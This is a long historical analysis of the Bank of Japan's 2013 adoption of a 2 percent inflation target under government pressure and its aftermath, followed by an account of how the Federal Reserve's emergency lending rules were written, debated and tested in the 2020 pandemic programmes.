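Japanese consumer prices fell by an average of 0.3 percent a year between 1998 and 2012, according to *Inflation Targeting in Japan, 2013–2023* by Haruhiko Kuroda, who became governor of the Bank of Japan in 2013. Even deflation this slow matters when interest rates cannot fall further. A firm that borrows at zero while prices fall by 1 percent a year pays a real interest rate of 1 percent, because it repays the loan in money that buys more than the money it borrowed. If the firm expects prices to rise by 2 percent, the real rate on the same loan is minus 2 percent. A central bank that has cut its rate to zero can therefore make borrowing cheaper by persuading people to expect inflation. This was the main economic argument for a higher target.

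Masaaki Shirakawa, governor from 2008 to 2013, doubted that monetary policy could do so much. In his memoir, he blames deflation mostly on stagnant wages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Witness to the Bank of Japan Looks Back*. Employers kept their staff during recessions, and workers accepted small pay rises in return. He also worried about ageing, because he expected the number of workers to fall by 0.6 percent a year during the 2010s. If he was right, the Bank could supply cheap money, but firms and the government had to find ways to raise growth.

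After 2008, investors treated the yen as a safe place for their money, which pushed up its value and hurt Japanese exporters. In November 2009 the government declared that the economy was in deflation, and politicians kept pressing Shirakawa to do more until his term ended. Japan had six prime ministers during his five years as governor.

The Bank had avoided committing itself to a number. From 2006 it published an "understanding" of price stability, a range covering the views of individual board members. In February 2012 it replaced this with a "goal" of inflation above zero and no higher than 2 percent, which it set at 1 percent "for the time being". Shirakawa (2012), in *The Bank of Japan's efforts toward overcoming deflation*, explained that the Bank had avoided the word "target" because many people in Japan thought a target would force it to adjust policy automatically. He expected the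 Bank to review the number once a year.

An editorial in The Japan Times later called this goal "rather loose", and the Bank did not reach even 1 percent. Shirakawa denied that the Bank had been timid. At the end of 2011 it held government bonds worth 14.2 percent of GDP, compared with 10.8 percent for the Federal Reserve and 2.2 percent for the European Central Bank. But those two banks had expanded their balance sheets much faster since 2008, so Japanese critics could say that the Bank was doing too little.

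The government, led by the Democratic Party of Japan, tried persuasion. On 30 October 2012 it issued a joint document with the Bank in which both agreed to work to end deflation "as early as possible". The same day, the Bank eased policy for the second month in a row, adding 11 trillion yen to its asset purchases and planning a new scheme to fund bank lending. *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2012) records reporters asking whether the document was an accord and whether it harmed the Bank's independence. Osamu Fujimura, the chief cabinet secretary, would not call it an accord and preferred "shared understanding". The document did not change the 1 percent inflation goal, and the Bank forecast that inflation would still be below 1 percent in the 2014 fiscal year.

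### Thirty days of bargaining

Abe's Liberal Democratic Party campaigned for a 2 percent target in the lower house election of 16 December 2012, and Abe himself called for unlimited monetary easing. His coalition won more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to pass a law even if the upper house rejected it, so a threat to rewrite the Bank of Japan Act was credible.

The Bank's Policy Board met a few days after the election. Shirakawa asked about the 2 percent target, "Is it really achievable in a decent amount of time?", according to records the Bank released a decade later (The Japan Times, 2023). On 23 December Abe said that his government would consider revising the Act if the Bank did not adopt the target at its January meeting (ForexLive, citing the Kyodo news agency). He returned to the subject at a press conference on 4 January. On 9 January he formally asked Shirakawa to raise the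 goal to 2 percent at a meeting of the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, a body of ministers and outside members that the prime minister chairs (Central Banking, *BoJ formally asked to double inflation target*).

Shirakawa feared that a new law would go beyond setting an inflation target. According to a Nippon.com review of his memoir, *Tumultuous Times*, threats came every day and an amendment letting the prime minister dismiss the governor seemed likely. The existing Act did not allow dismissal over policy. Shirakawa also worried that an open quarrel with the government would unsettle markets, and he wondered whether the public would accept a central bank that refused newly elected politicians' demands. He weighed these concerns against the risk of adopting a policy that financial experts thought could do lasting damage.

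Shirakawa chose to negotiate, and the Bank's staff drafted a statement with the government, which he put to the Policy Board on 22 January. The Bank of Japan's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Meeting on January 21 and 22, 2013* (2013) record his argument that cheap money would help only if firms and households chose to use it, so the government had to create better conditions for investment. He added that the Bank was about to buy more government bonds, and it was increasingly important that the public should not think it was printing money to pay for government spending. A written agreement would set out each side's duties. He probably wanted something in return for a concession he could no longer avoid, and the Bank most needed a public promise from the government to control the debt.

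The Board approved the target and then the Joint Statement, each by seven votes to two. Takehiro Sato and Takahide Kiuchi voted against both. They pointed out that Japan had rarely had 2 percent inflation in the previous twenty years, so the public associated stable prices with a much lower rate. They argued that announcing a higher number would not change what people expected. They also thought the target should not come before the reforms it depended on, which had barely started. If the reforms failed, they warned, the Bank would miss its target and lose credibility. They were willing to use the word "target" but wanted to keep the number at 1 percent for the time being.

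The minutes also suggest that economics alone did not persuade the majority. The Board judged the right rate of inflation by three criteria: how far the price index overstates inflation, how large a safety margin the Bank needs so that it can cut interest rates in a recession, and what rate of price increase the public regards as stable. Less than a year earlier, these criteria had led members to 1 percent, and they now agreed that the findings on all three "had not changed materially".

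The threat is the most plausible explanation for the timing, though supporters of the change gave other reasons. Many expected the government's reforms to raise growth and inflation. Some thought a joint announcement by the Bank and the government could shift expectations, which the Bank could not do alone. Both arguments were reasonable, but they relied on promises from a government less than four weeks old. A few supporters argued that matching the 2 percent that other rich countries aimed for would help keep the yen stable over the long run. If prices rise by 1 percent a year in Japan and 2 percent elsewhere, the yen tends to gain about 1 percent a year. This argument was also reasonable, but it had been just as good in February 2012.

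After the meeting, the finance minister, Taro Aso, appeared alongside Shirakawa and Akira Amari, the minister for economic policy. According to ForexLive's summary, *In a joint statement with Amari and Shirakawa…*, they said the government was not considering changes to the law "at this time", which withdrew the threat but left the government free to renew it later.

### The promises in the Joint Statement

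The Cabinet Office, Ministry of Finance and Bank of Japan's *Joint Statement of the Government and the Bank of Japan* (2013) is about a page long. Its central sentence is that "the Bank sets the price stability target at 2 percent", measured by the yearly change in consumer prices. This wording matters because it names the Bank as setting the target, a decision the Act had left to it. The Bank thus kept its goal independence on paper while accepting a figure from a party's election campaign.

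The Bank also promised to "pursue monetary easing and aim to achieve this target at the earliest possible time", but it attached two qualifications, either of which a governor could cite to move slowly. First, it would watch for risks to lasting growth, including "the accumulation of financial imbalances", meaning borrowing booms like the one that had ended in Japan's crash of the early 1990s. Second, it tied the target to efforts outside the Bank, since it expected the inflation rate consistent with stable prices to rise as Japan became more competitive.

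The 2 percent target had no deadline. Aso, Amari and Shirakawa agreed on 22 January that it was hard to set a clear one. Three days later, in *The roles, missions and challenges of the central bank*, Shirakawa (2013) defended the lack of a deadline by noting that central banks abroad did not set dates either. Inflation had averaged only 0.5 percent from 1985 to 2011 and 1.3 percent even during the boom of the late 1980s, so he argued that nobody could predict how firms and households would behave if it rose to 2 percent. He described the new framework as flexible inflation targeting.

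The government promised to manage the economy flexibly and to take "all possible decisive policy actions" to reform it, such as supporting research, cutting regulation and making better use of the tax system. On public debt, it promised to "steadily promote measures aimed at establishing a sustainable fiscal structure". Anyone could check the Bank's progress against the monthly consumer price index, but the government's promises included no numbers to check. The government had already announced a 10.3 trillion yen stimulus package that month.

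Another board member noticed the same imbalance as Kiuchi and Sato, and argued that the target would influence expectations less unless the statement made clear that the government shared responsibility for reaching it. The final text does not make this clear.

The Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy would regularly review monetary policy, prices, employment, public finances and economic reform. The Cabinet Office's representative told the Policy Board that the government wanted the Bank to use these meetings to stay accountable to the public. The governor therefore had to explain himself at a council chaired by the prime minister, where the government also reviewed its own reforms. Neither the Bank nor the government faced a penalty for failing, whereas New Zealand's 1989 law had put its central bank governor's job at risk.

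### Whether the Bank gave way

Many observers thought the Bank had surrendered. Central Banking's *Fears over BoJ independence as central bank bows to government* reported that several economists believed the episode had damaged its independence. The Japan Times editorial was milder and said the Bank had given in "to some extent". The Cabinet Office's representative told the Policy Board that the statement was a "regime change".

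Morgan (2013), in *The Bank of Japan's new monetary policy framework*, disagreed with both the alarm and the excitement about the target. He thought the Bank had accepted the number under pressure but considered the pressure legitimate, since governments in many countries set inflation targets and the Bank could still choose its instruments. The target was unusual because other countries had adopted theirs to bring inflation down, and he knew of no recent case of a country using one to push it up. He also doubted that the Bank would do much to reach the target, because it had no deadline and faced no penalty for missing it.

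The Bank's plan for asset purchases supports him. From January 2014 it would buy 13 trillion yen of assets a month, or 156 trillion a year, with no end date. But 10 trillion of each month's purchases would be Treasury bills, which the government repays within months. The Bank's staff calculated that its bill holdings would level off at 30 trillion yen, or three months of purchases, once repayments matched new purchases. Its holdings of government bonds would level off at 48 trillion yen. The programme would therefore grow by only about 10 trillion yen in 2014, compared with the 36 trillion already planned for 2013.

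Buying bills would also do little to encourage lending. Bills paid almost no interest, and neither did the deposits that commercial banks kept at the Bank of Japan, so a bank that sold a bill to the central bank exchanged one safe asset for a similar one.

The day after the Joint Statement, the Bank was already stressing the government's duty to fix the economy's structural problems, according to Central Banking's *BoJ says onus for recovery is now back with the government*. Shirakawa had accepted the 2 percent target but kept control of how fast to pursue it. This was a considerable success for a governor who had expected a new law, but whether it lasted depended on his successor. Morgan predicted that the government would choose someone partly for his willingness to ease policy, and that larger measures would follow later in the year.

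### Three new people on a board of nine

Shirakawa's term ran until 8 April 2013, but he left on 19 March, when his two deputies' terms ended. This let the new leadership start together and gave the government the change it wanted three weeks earlier. The Diet approved Kuroda as governor on 15 March. He had been a senior Ministry of Finance official and then president of the Asian Development Bank, and Bloomberg's *BOJ Minutes Show Kuroda's 'Shock and Awe' Approach Wasn't for Long-Term* describes him as "handpicked" by Abe. One of the new deputies, Kikuo Iwata, was an economist who had spent years criticising the Bank for tolerating deflation. The other, Hiroshi Nakaso, came from inside the Bank.

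Two votes four weeks apart show how much these appointments mattered. At Shirakawa's last meeting, on 7 March, Sayuri Shirai proposed starting the open-ended purchases immediately and combining them with the Bank's regular bond buying. The Board rejected her proposal by eight votes to one. On 4 April, at Kuroda's first meeting, the Board unanimously adopted a much larger version of the same idea. Six of the nine members had also voted in March, five of them against Shirai. Economic conditions do not explain the reversal, since the Bank thought the economy had stopped weakening.

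The Bank of Japan's *Introduction of the "Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing"* (2013) set out the new programme. The Bank would add about 50 trillion yen a year to its holdings of government bonds and raise the average remaining term of the bonds it bought from slightly less than three years to about seven. It would also double its holdings of exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares). It aimed to reach 2 percent inflation "with a time horizon of about two years", although the Joint Statement contained no such deadline.

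| Trillion yen | End of 2012, actual | End of 2014, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary base (cash plus banks' deposits at the Bank of Japan) | 138 | 270 |
| Government bonds held by the Bank | 89 | 190 |
| Exchange-traded funds held by the Bank | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Banknotes in circulation | 87 | 90 |

The last row explains another decision made that day. Since 2001 the Bank had followed a "banknote principle" to guard against financing the government's deficits. Under this principle, the long-term government bonds it bought in its regular operations could not exceed the value of banknotes in circulation. The new purchases would break this limit, so the Bank suspended the principle, citing the government's promise in the Joint Statement to put public finances on a sustainable path. Shirakawa had wanted that promise, which contained no numbers, as protection for the Bank. Under Kuroda, it helped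 to justify removing a numerical limit on bond purchases.

Kiuchi cast the only vote against continuing the programme for as long as it took to reach the target. He wanted two years of intensive effort, after which the Board could reconsider. Others had doubts but voted in favour. According to Bloomberg's account of the full record, Sato said the programme had an element of "gambling", and Ryuzo Miyao said the Bank would not "carry on for years and years without a limit", though the programme went on for more than a decade.

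### Inflation after 2013

At first the programme seemed to work. Consumer prices excluding fresh food fell by 0.5 percent in the year to March 2013, according to a Kyodo report carried by Nordot. By December they were rising by 1.3 percent, according to Jiji Press's *BOJ Policymakers Showed Expectations for 2 Pct Inflation in 2013* (2024). The yen weakened and share prices rose. According to Kuroda, inflation reached 1.4 percent by the spring of 2014.

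Inflation then fell back. In April 2014 the government raised its consumption tax from 5 to 8 percent, and households spent less. Oil dropped from about $100 a barrel to less than $30 by early 2016. The Bank of Japan increased its bond purchases in October 2014, eventually to 80 trillion yen a year, but inflation was zero in 2015.

In January 2016 the Bank began charging commercial banks 0.1 percent on part of their deposits, a policy known as negative interest rates. The Board approved it by five votes to four. Adnkronos' *Many BOJ Policymakers Worried over Negative Rate Policy* (2026) notes that Kuroda and both deputies were in the majority. The other two votes in favour came from Yutaka Harada and Yukitoshi Funo, whom Abe's government had appointed in 2015. All four members who voted against, including Sato, Kiuchi and Shirai, had joined the Board before Abe took office. The vote split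 exactly by who had appointed the members, even though the Joint Statement applied equally to all nine. In September 2016 the Bank added a target of around zero for the ten-year government bond yield, a policy it called yield curve control.

None of this brought inflation to 2 percent. Kuroda's own figures, which exclude the direct effect of tax increases, put inflation between minus 0.4 and 1.1 percent for the years 2013 to 2021. In April 2021 the Bank forecast inflation of 1 percent for fiscal 2023, which Jiji Press took as confirmation that Kuroda would miss the target during his term. Inflation passed 2 percent only because energy and food prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it peaked at 4.2 percent in January 2023. Kuroda attributed the increase almost entirely to import prices.

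He still thought the policy had succeeded in a more limited way, and argued that Japan could not have escaped deflation without a clear target. There is some evidence for this. Inflation averaged about 0.5 percent from 2013 to 2019, compared with minus 0.3 percent in the fifteen years before. Hourly wages rose by 1.1 percent a year between 2013 and 2022 after falling by 0.4 percent a year, and employment grew by almost 5 million. But when Shirakawa warned that 2 percent would be very hard to reach, he had calculated the same 0.5 percent average for 1985 to 2011. Sato and Kiuchi were right that announcing a higher number would not by itself change expectations, and even enormous purchases changed them slowly.

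Kazuo Ueda, who succeeded Kuroda in April 2023, waited almost another year to be sure inflation would last. On 19 March 2024 the Bank raised its short-term rate from minus 0.1 percent to between zero and 0.1 percent and ended yield curve control. By then it held about 590 trillion yen of government bonds, roughly half of the total outstanding. This was more than six times as much as it held at the end of 2012.

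### The government's side of the bargain

The government only partly kept its promises on growth. More women and older people took jobs, and Kuroda noted in 2023 that a larger share of women worked in Japan than in the United States. But economic growth averaged only about 0.9 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, not much more than the 0.6 percent of the preceding fifteen years. The government could still claim to have honoured the Joint Statement, because the statement promised measures rather than results.

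The government's record on public finances was weaker. It carried out the 2014 consumption tax increase, which an earlier law required, but postponed the next one from 2015 to 2019. It had planned to balance the budget, excluding interest payments, by the 2020 fiscal year, but gave up that date in 2018. The bargain also contained a conflict that nobody had resolved in 2013. Raising the consumption tax was the clearest step towards sustainable finances, but it reduced consumer spending and made the Bank's inflation target harder to reach.

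Low interest rates also made it easier to put off difficult budget decisions. According to Kuroda, the government paid about 10 trillion yen a year in interest around 2000 and only 8 trillion in 2023, although its debt had more than tripled. He expected interest payments to rise to about 30 trillion yen within five or six years of a return to normal rates, and said he did not know "whether politicians understand the situation". Shirakawa had described the danger three days after signing the Joint Statement. He said that each time the European Central Bank calmed the markets during the European debt crisis, governments lost the will to reform. Its support could only "buy time", he said, and low rates in Japan went on to give the government far more time than he had intended.

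### What the threat added to the appointments

Shirakawa's term was due to end eleven weeks after the Joint Statement, so Abe could have waited for a new governor who might propose the 2 percent target himself. On a narrow view, the threat brought the target forward by a few months.

It also made Kuroda's task easier. A governor and two deputies have three of the nine votes. Of the other six members, four had already voted for the 2 percent target under Shirakawa and two had opposed it. If the goal had still been 1 percent when Kuroda arrived, he would have had to persuade the others to change it and expand purchases at the same time. Instead, the Bank could cite its "clear commitment" from January in the April decision and present the purchases as the way to fulfil it. The threat had changed the goal before the appointments determined how hard the Bank would pursue it.

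Leaving the law alone had advantages for Abe too. He avoided a long debate in the Diet about central bank independence, and he did not have to specify who would be responsible if inflation stayed low. The appointments still needed the consent of both houses, and his coalition lacked a majority in the upper house. Kuroda therefore needed some opposition support, which gave the opposition a say over the choice of governor that it did not have over the new target.

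The Joint Statement was flexible enough to survive several changes of policy. *Five Years at the Bank of Japan*, a Nippon.com article on Kuroda's first term, argued that the Bank had become too rigid and should return to Shirakawa's understanding of the statement while keeping the target. When Ueda took over, investors speculated that the government would rewrite the statement to let him end the easing. According to investingLive's *Bank of Japan April 2023 meeting Minutes*, he and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida agreed that it did not need to change yet. Ueda raised rates eleven months later under the same text, which was still in force when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in 2025.

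## How the lending limits were written into rules and tested, 2013 to 2023

Japan's Joint Statement constrained the central bank only as much as its governor wished. The limits that Congress put on section 13(3) in 2010 carried a similar risk, because Congress told the Federal Reserve to write the detailed rules for its own emergency lending. The Federal Reserve's first draft added almost nothing to the statute. After complaints from both parties, it adopted a stricter rule in November 2015. But in the 2020 pandemic, the rule mattered less than the Treasury Secretary's veto, which Steven Mnuchin used to close several programmes that the Federal Reserve wanted to keep open.

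### A draft that repeated the statute

The 2010 act called for a rule "as soon as is practicable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federal Reserve (2013) announced a proposal on 23 December 2013, after consulting the Treasury. The delay had little practical effect because the Federal Reserve believed it could lend under the amended section 13(3) without a rule.

The proposal, which the Federal Reserve (2014) published in the government's official journal in January, mostly copied Congress's wording, including the ban on rescuing a single company and the narrow definition of insolvency. It set no minimum number of borrowers, no penalty interest rate and no end date, though the Federal Reserve promised to review each programme "periodically".

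Critics noticed that a ban on helping one company might still allow a programme that helped two. American Banker reported that the Federal Reserve had defined "broad-based" as at least two institutions. The draft rule contained no such number, but that was a natural way to read it.

The Federal Reserve received fewer than a dozen comments on the draft. The most influential was an August 2014 letter to Janet Yellen, then the Fed chair, from members of Congress of both parties. Hamilton (2014), in *House and Senate Members Ask Fed to Tighten Emergency Lending Proposals*, names the leading signatories as Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat known for criticizing large banks, and David Vitter, a Republican, and Representatives Scott Garrett and Michael Capuano. They complained that the draft still allowed lending "plainly intended to help a handful of financial institutions" (quoted in The District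 Sentinel).

Some of their historical claims were doubtful. They said the Federal Reserve had provided over $13 trillion in crisis loans at below-market rates. Lending under section 13(3) never exceeded $710 billion at any one time, so the $13 trillion total presumably counts short loans again each time a borrower renewed them. The Congressional Research Service also rejects the claim about rates. The Federal Reserve charged more than market rates, but those rates were very low because it was cutting its own policy rate towards zero. The complaint about the draft was still sound, because it concerned what the wording would permit in a future crisis.

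In May 2015 Warren and Vitter introduced a bill to set the limits directly. According to *Warren, Vitter Introduce Bailout Prevention Act* (2015), from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, at least five institutions would have to be able to take part in a lending programme "in a significant manner". The Federal Reserve and all of a borrower's other regulators would have to certify that the borrower was solvent, using four months of figures on its assets and debts, and explain their analysis in writing. The interest rate on loans would have to be at least 5 percentage points above the Treasury's borrowing rate. The Federal Reserve could make exceptions, but it would have to end the programme if Congress did not approve within 30 days.

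Ben Bernanke, who had left the Federal Reserve in 2014, replied in Brookings' *Warren-Vitter and the lender of last resort* (2015) that no bank would borrow on such terms. Publishing a solvency analysis would identify the borrower, and paying 5 points extra would show that nobody else would lend to it. Other lenders would then pull their money out faster. Bernanke cited Northern Rock, a British bank that suffered a run almost as soon as the BBC reported its loan from the Bank of England in 2007. He argued that Bagehot could recommend a high rate because central banks in his time lent in strict confidence. Bernanke also thought a borrower would gain little from a programme that Congress might end within a month.

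This is a strong argument against immediate publication and a very high rate. It is a much weaker argument against requiring at least five borrowers, which reveals nothing about any of them. The Federal Reserve adopted that part of the bill almost unchanged.

### What the critics won in 2015

The Federal Reserve announced its final rule on 30 November 2015, and the rule took effect on 1 January 2016. The table compares the final rule with the draft and with the Warren and Vitter bill.

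| | Draft, December 2013 | Warren and Vitter bill, May 2015 | Final rule, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible borrowers | No minimum | At least five, able to take part significantly | At least five |
| Who counts as insolvent | Firms in formal insolvency proceedings | Any firm that its regulators will not certify as solvent | Also firms generally not paying undisputed debts over the past 90 days, and others the Federal Reserve finds insolvent |
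| Interest rate | No penalty rate | At least 5 points above the Treasury rate | Above the market rate in normal times |
| End date | None, but periodic reviews | Exceptions end after 30 days without a vote of Congress | One year, with reviews at least every six months; renewable |
| Role of Congress | Receives reports | Votes on exceptions | Receives reports |

Yellen (2015) wrote to Vitter on the day of the announcement to explain five areas of change and credited him and other commenters with prompting several of them. The minimum of five clearly came from Congress, since the Federal Reserve (2015) noted when explaining the rule that "one legislative proposal" contained it. The penalty rate and the wider definition of insolvency also addressed points Vitter had raised.

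The new interest rate clause requires only that an emergency loan cost more than firms pay in normal times, so the loan can still be far cheaper than anything the market offers in a panic. Suppose that firms usually pay 1 point more than the Treasury to borrow, and 7 points more in a panic. A loan at 2 points above the Treasury rate would satisfy the rule. The bill would have required at least 5 points. The Federal Reserve argued that it could not fix one margin in advance for every kind of loan, and instead listed factors it would consider.

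The insolvency clause also leaves room for judgement. The firm in the earlier example, with assets of $90 billion, debts of $100 billion and no formal proceeding, passes the 90-day test if it is still paying its bills. The Federal Reserve may still find the firm insolvent from its accounts, but may also rely on a written certificate from the firm. That certificate covers formal proceedings, unpaid debts and any plan to pass the money to an insolvent company, but does not require the firm to declare that its assets exceed its debts. A firm that knowingly lies in the certificate must repay at once, and the Federal Reserve will refer it to law enforcement.

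The Federal Reserve refused to limit the types of collateral it would accept or to require independent appraisals. It also rejected a suggestion that it seek a joint resolution of Congress before lending, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must for some emergency actions, because it said only Congress could decide when Congress should act.

The statute required the Treasury Secretary's approval to establish a programme. In response to a complaint about open-ended lending, the Federal Reserve's final rule added an end date and required both the Secretary's approval and five votes on the Board for each renewal. This let the Secretary block a programme's renewal as well as its creation, a change that received little attention at the time.

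### Could a programme still rescue a few named firms?

The simplest way to try to get around the limits would be a joint programme for two failing companies, such as Bear Stearns and AIG. The final rule would bar it for having fewer than five eligible borrowers. It would still be barred with four more failing companies, because the rule also prohibits any programme designed to help "one or more" specific companies avoid bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve says explicitly that meeting the five-borrower minimum does not excuse a programme with that purpose.

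Sending the money through a healthy bank, as in the first loan to Bear Stearns, would also break the rule, which forbids lending to anyone who is borrowing in order to lend to an insolvent firm. Bear Stearns might have escaped that clause because it paid its debts until its last days, but the ban on saving specific companies would still have applied.

It is less clear whether the rule would allow the 2008 loans to the securities affiliates of four dealers, which the 2010 statute did not clearly forbid. The rule requires at least five borrowers, but it counts "persons or entities" rather than corporate groups, so four dealers with several affiliates each might qualify. The Federal Reserve would then have to show that the loans supported a whole market or sector.

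The rule is harder to apply when a programme's conditions happen to fit a failing firm. If one large insurer were close to collapse while five others were sound, the Federal Reserve could announce loans for every insurer above a certain size, citing stress across the industry. Six firms would be eligible and only one would borrow. The programme would meet the minimum number of eligible firms and serve an identifiable sector, and the troubled insurer would have paid its bills for the past 90 days. The programme would be unlawful only if its purpose was to save that one firm. Officials might honestly fear a run on all six, and the Board and the Treasury Secretary, who judge the purpose beforehand, would want the programme to go ahead. The rule requires them to publish, within seven days, a description of the market they mean to help, which at least gives critics something to check.

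The minimum of five eligible borrowers is also vague. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) points out that the rule does not specify whether it must be met when a programme opens or only at some point while the programme runs. If the second reading is right, the minimum would restrict very little.

Elizabeth Warren welcomed the rule but warned of "loopholes" of this kind in her Senate office's *Fed's New Bailout Rule is a Step in the Right Direction* (2015). Vitter called the rule the Federal Reserve's first real admission that it needed to do more. The rule blocks the methods used for Bear Stearns and AIG, but it depends heavily on officials' good faith not to describe a rescue as support for a market.

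### The House tries to go further

Eleven days before the announcement, the House of Representatives had passed a much tougher bill, H.R. 3189, the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act. It would have allowed emergency lending only when circumstances threatened US financial stability. The old phrase, "unusual and exigent circumstances", had never required such a threat. In 1966, for example, the Board authorised loans to institutions outside the Federal Reserve System because some of them might face unusual withdrawals, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation.

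The bill also would have required the approval of nine of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents, in addition to five Board members. This would have made lending harder without giving elected officials any more say, since neither voters nor the president chooses the heads of the Reserve Banks. Regulators would have had to certify each borrower's solvency, and only firms engaged mainly in finance could have borrowed. The bill expressly excluded state and local governments.

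Its minimum interest rate was the sum of a rate that the Federal Reserve charges weaker banks and the extra yield that investors demand on the bonds of distressed companies. If the first were 1 percent and the second 10 percentage points, even a sound firm would pay at least 11 percent. Bernanke's objection to the Warren and Vitter bill applies more strongly here.

Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, argued that the 2010 act "tried but failed to rein in the Fed's emergency lending authority". Labonte and Murphy (2016), in *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*, quote his complaint that the final rule left "the door wide open to future taxpayer-funded bailouts". Yellen replied that the bill would in effect take away the Federal Reserve's remaining power to respond to a crisis. Jerome Powell, then a member of the Board, thought the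 2010 act had struck a reasonable balance and that nobody could predict where the next threat would appear.

Hensarling's main economic argument was moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A firm that expects emergency loans has less reason to hold cash or to borrow for long periods. The Congressional Research Service answers that firms outside banking could hardly have relied on section 13(3) before 2008, because the Federal Reserve had not used it to lend to them for more than seventy years. That answer fits the 2008 crisis well but is a weaker defence of the power afterwards, because by 2015 every large firm knew that the Federal Reserve might lend.

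Discretion can also cause panic. Investors who had seen Bear Stearns rescued expected the same for Lehman Brothers and were shocked when it failed. Yellen could point to the programmes that calmed whole markets in 2008, while Hensarling could point to the inconsistent treatment of single firms that year.

The House put the same provisions into H.R. 10, the Financial Choice Act, and passed it on 8 June 2017. Neither bill became law. When the pandemic arrived, the Federal Reserve was still operating under the 2010 statute and its 2015 rule.

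### The programmes of 2020

In March 2020 investors sold almost every kind of asset for cash. On 17 and 18 March the Federal Reserve, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, reopened versions of three programmes from 2008: purchases of commercial paper, loans to primary dealers, and loans to banks that bought assets from money market funds. Days later it revived the programme for asset-backed securities and announced two programmes unlike any from 2008, one to buy new corporate bonds and one to buy those already in the market.

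In April the Federal Reserve announced a Main Street Lending Program for small and mid-sized businesses, later extended to non-profit organisations, and a Municipal Liquidity Facility to buy the debt of states, cities and counties. It also began lending to banks against the forgivable loans they made to small employers under the Paycheck Protection Program. The Federal Reserve had made a few direct loans to businesses in the 1930s, but it had never used section 13(3) to lend to state and local governments. In March, the Congressional Research Service had noted that such loans might have trouble meeting the statute's requirements.

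The 2010 act required enough security to protect taxpayers from losses, but many of the new borrowers had no good collateral, so Treasury money served as the security instead. At first this money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve that Congress had created to manage the value of the dollar. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thinks the legality of this use was not straightforward. Congress removed much of the doubt on 27 March with the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that provided at least $454 billion to support Federal Reserve lending to businesses, states and municipalities.

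For each programme, the Federal Reserve created a company and the Treasury bought a stake in it. The Federal Reserve lent the company the rest of the money it needed to buy loans or bonds, and the Treasury's stake would absorb the first losses. With $75 billion from the Treasury, for example, the corporate bond programmes could buy up to $750 billion of debt, and the Federal Reserve would lose money only if losses exceeded $75 billion. The arrangement protected the Federal Reserve more than it protected taxpayers, who would have paid for the Treasury's losses as well.

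The programmes bought only a tiny fraction of what they were allowed to.

| Programmes with CARES Act money | Limit, $ billion | Treasury money paid in, $ billion | Bought or lent, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 750 | 37.5 | about 14 |
| Main Street | 600 | 37.5 | 16.5 |
| States, cities and counties | 500 | 17.5 | about 6 |
| Asset-backed securities | 100 | 10 | about 4 |

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation calculated that these programmes held at most $40.5 billion, or about 2 percent of their combined limit. The Treasury had paid in $102.5 billion, so the Federal Reserve would have lost nothing even if every borrower had defaulted and repaid nothing. The programme for new corporate bonds bought none. Only the state of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority used the municipal programme, so no city borrowed from it directly.

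The programmes revived from 2008 lent more in the first weeks. Loans to support money market funds passed $50 billion in April 2020, and loans to dealers passed $30 billion.

The bond programmes may have worked despite lending little. A company can sell bonds more easily if investors know that the Federal Reserve stands ready to buy them, so an announcement can lower borrowing costs before any purchase. The Main Street programme could not work this way, because small firms borrow from banks rather than sell bonds. It helped only by making loans, and it made very few.

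Its terms explain much of this, because a business in serious trouble would struggle to qualify and a healthy one could usually borrow on better terms elsewhere. The loans lasted five years and carried interest 3 percentage points above a standard market rate, plus fees. The version for new loans had a minimum of $250,000, which fell to $100,000 at the end of October. It also capped a firm's total debt at four times its 2019 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and barred the firm from using the loan to pay off existing debt early. Banks had to check each borrower and keep 5 percent of the loan at their own risk.

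It is unclear whether the Treasury or the Federal Reserve insisted on this caution. Mnuchin said that his base case was to recover the government's money, and press reports suggested that the Federal Reserve wanted easier terms. But Randal Quarles, a vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, told senators that the law required loans that officials expected borrowers to repay. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation leans towards blaming the Treasury but admits that the evidence is mixed. The committee was not neutral about the programme, since its president, Hal Scott, and one of its chairs, Glenn Hubbard, had spent much of 2020 writing articles that called it too stingy.

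### November and December 2020

The programmes with CARES Act money were due to expire at the end of the year. Powell, who now chaired the Federal Reserve, had said that it was not yet time to put away its emergency tools and would not be "very soon". On 19 November, just over two weeks after President Trump lost the election, Mnuchin wrote to Powell refusing to extend the programmes and arguing that Congress had intended them to end with the year. He extended for 90 days four others that did not depend on CARES Act money, including those for commercial paper and primary dealers.

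The Federal Reserve objected publicly the same day, saying it would prefer to keep the full set of programmes as a backstop for an economy that was "still-strained and vulnerable". Central bankers seldom contradict a Treasury Secretary so openly. But the objection changed nothing, because under the 2015 rule the Board could not renew any programme without the Secretary's approval, even with five votes in favour.

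Mnuchin also asked for the unused money back, and the Federal Reserve had more choice about this request. The CARES Act stopped the Treasury from making new investments with "remaining funds" after 31 December. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, that phrase most likely did not cover money already invested in the programmes, so the Federal Reserve could have refused to return it. Powell agreed the next day to give back whatever the programmes did not need. The Federal Reserve thus conceded more than the law clearly required, perhaps to avoid a worse quarrel with the Treasury.

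A new Secretary could still have approved the programmes again in January, though with less money behind them. Pat Toomey, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, tried to prevent this through the relief bill that Congress was negotiating in December. His text would have blocked the closed programmes and any similar ones in future. Democrats objected that this would constrain the incoming Biden administration and weaken the Federal Reserve in the next crisis. The dispute delayed the relief package for several days.

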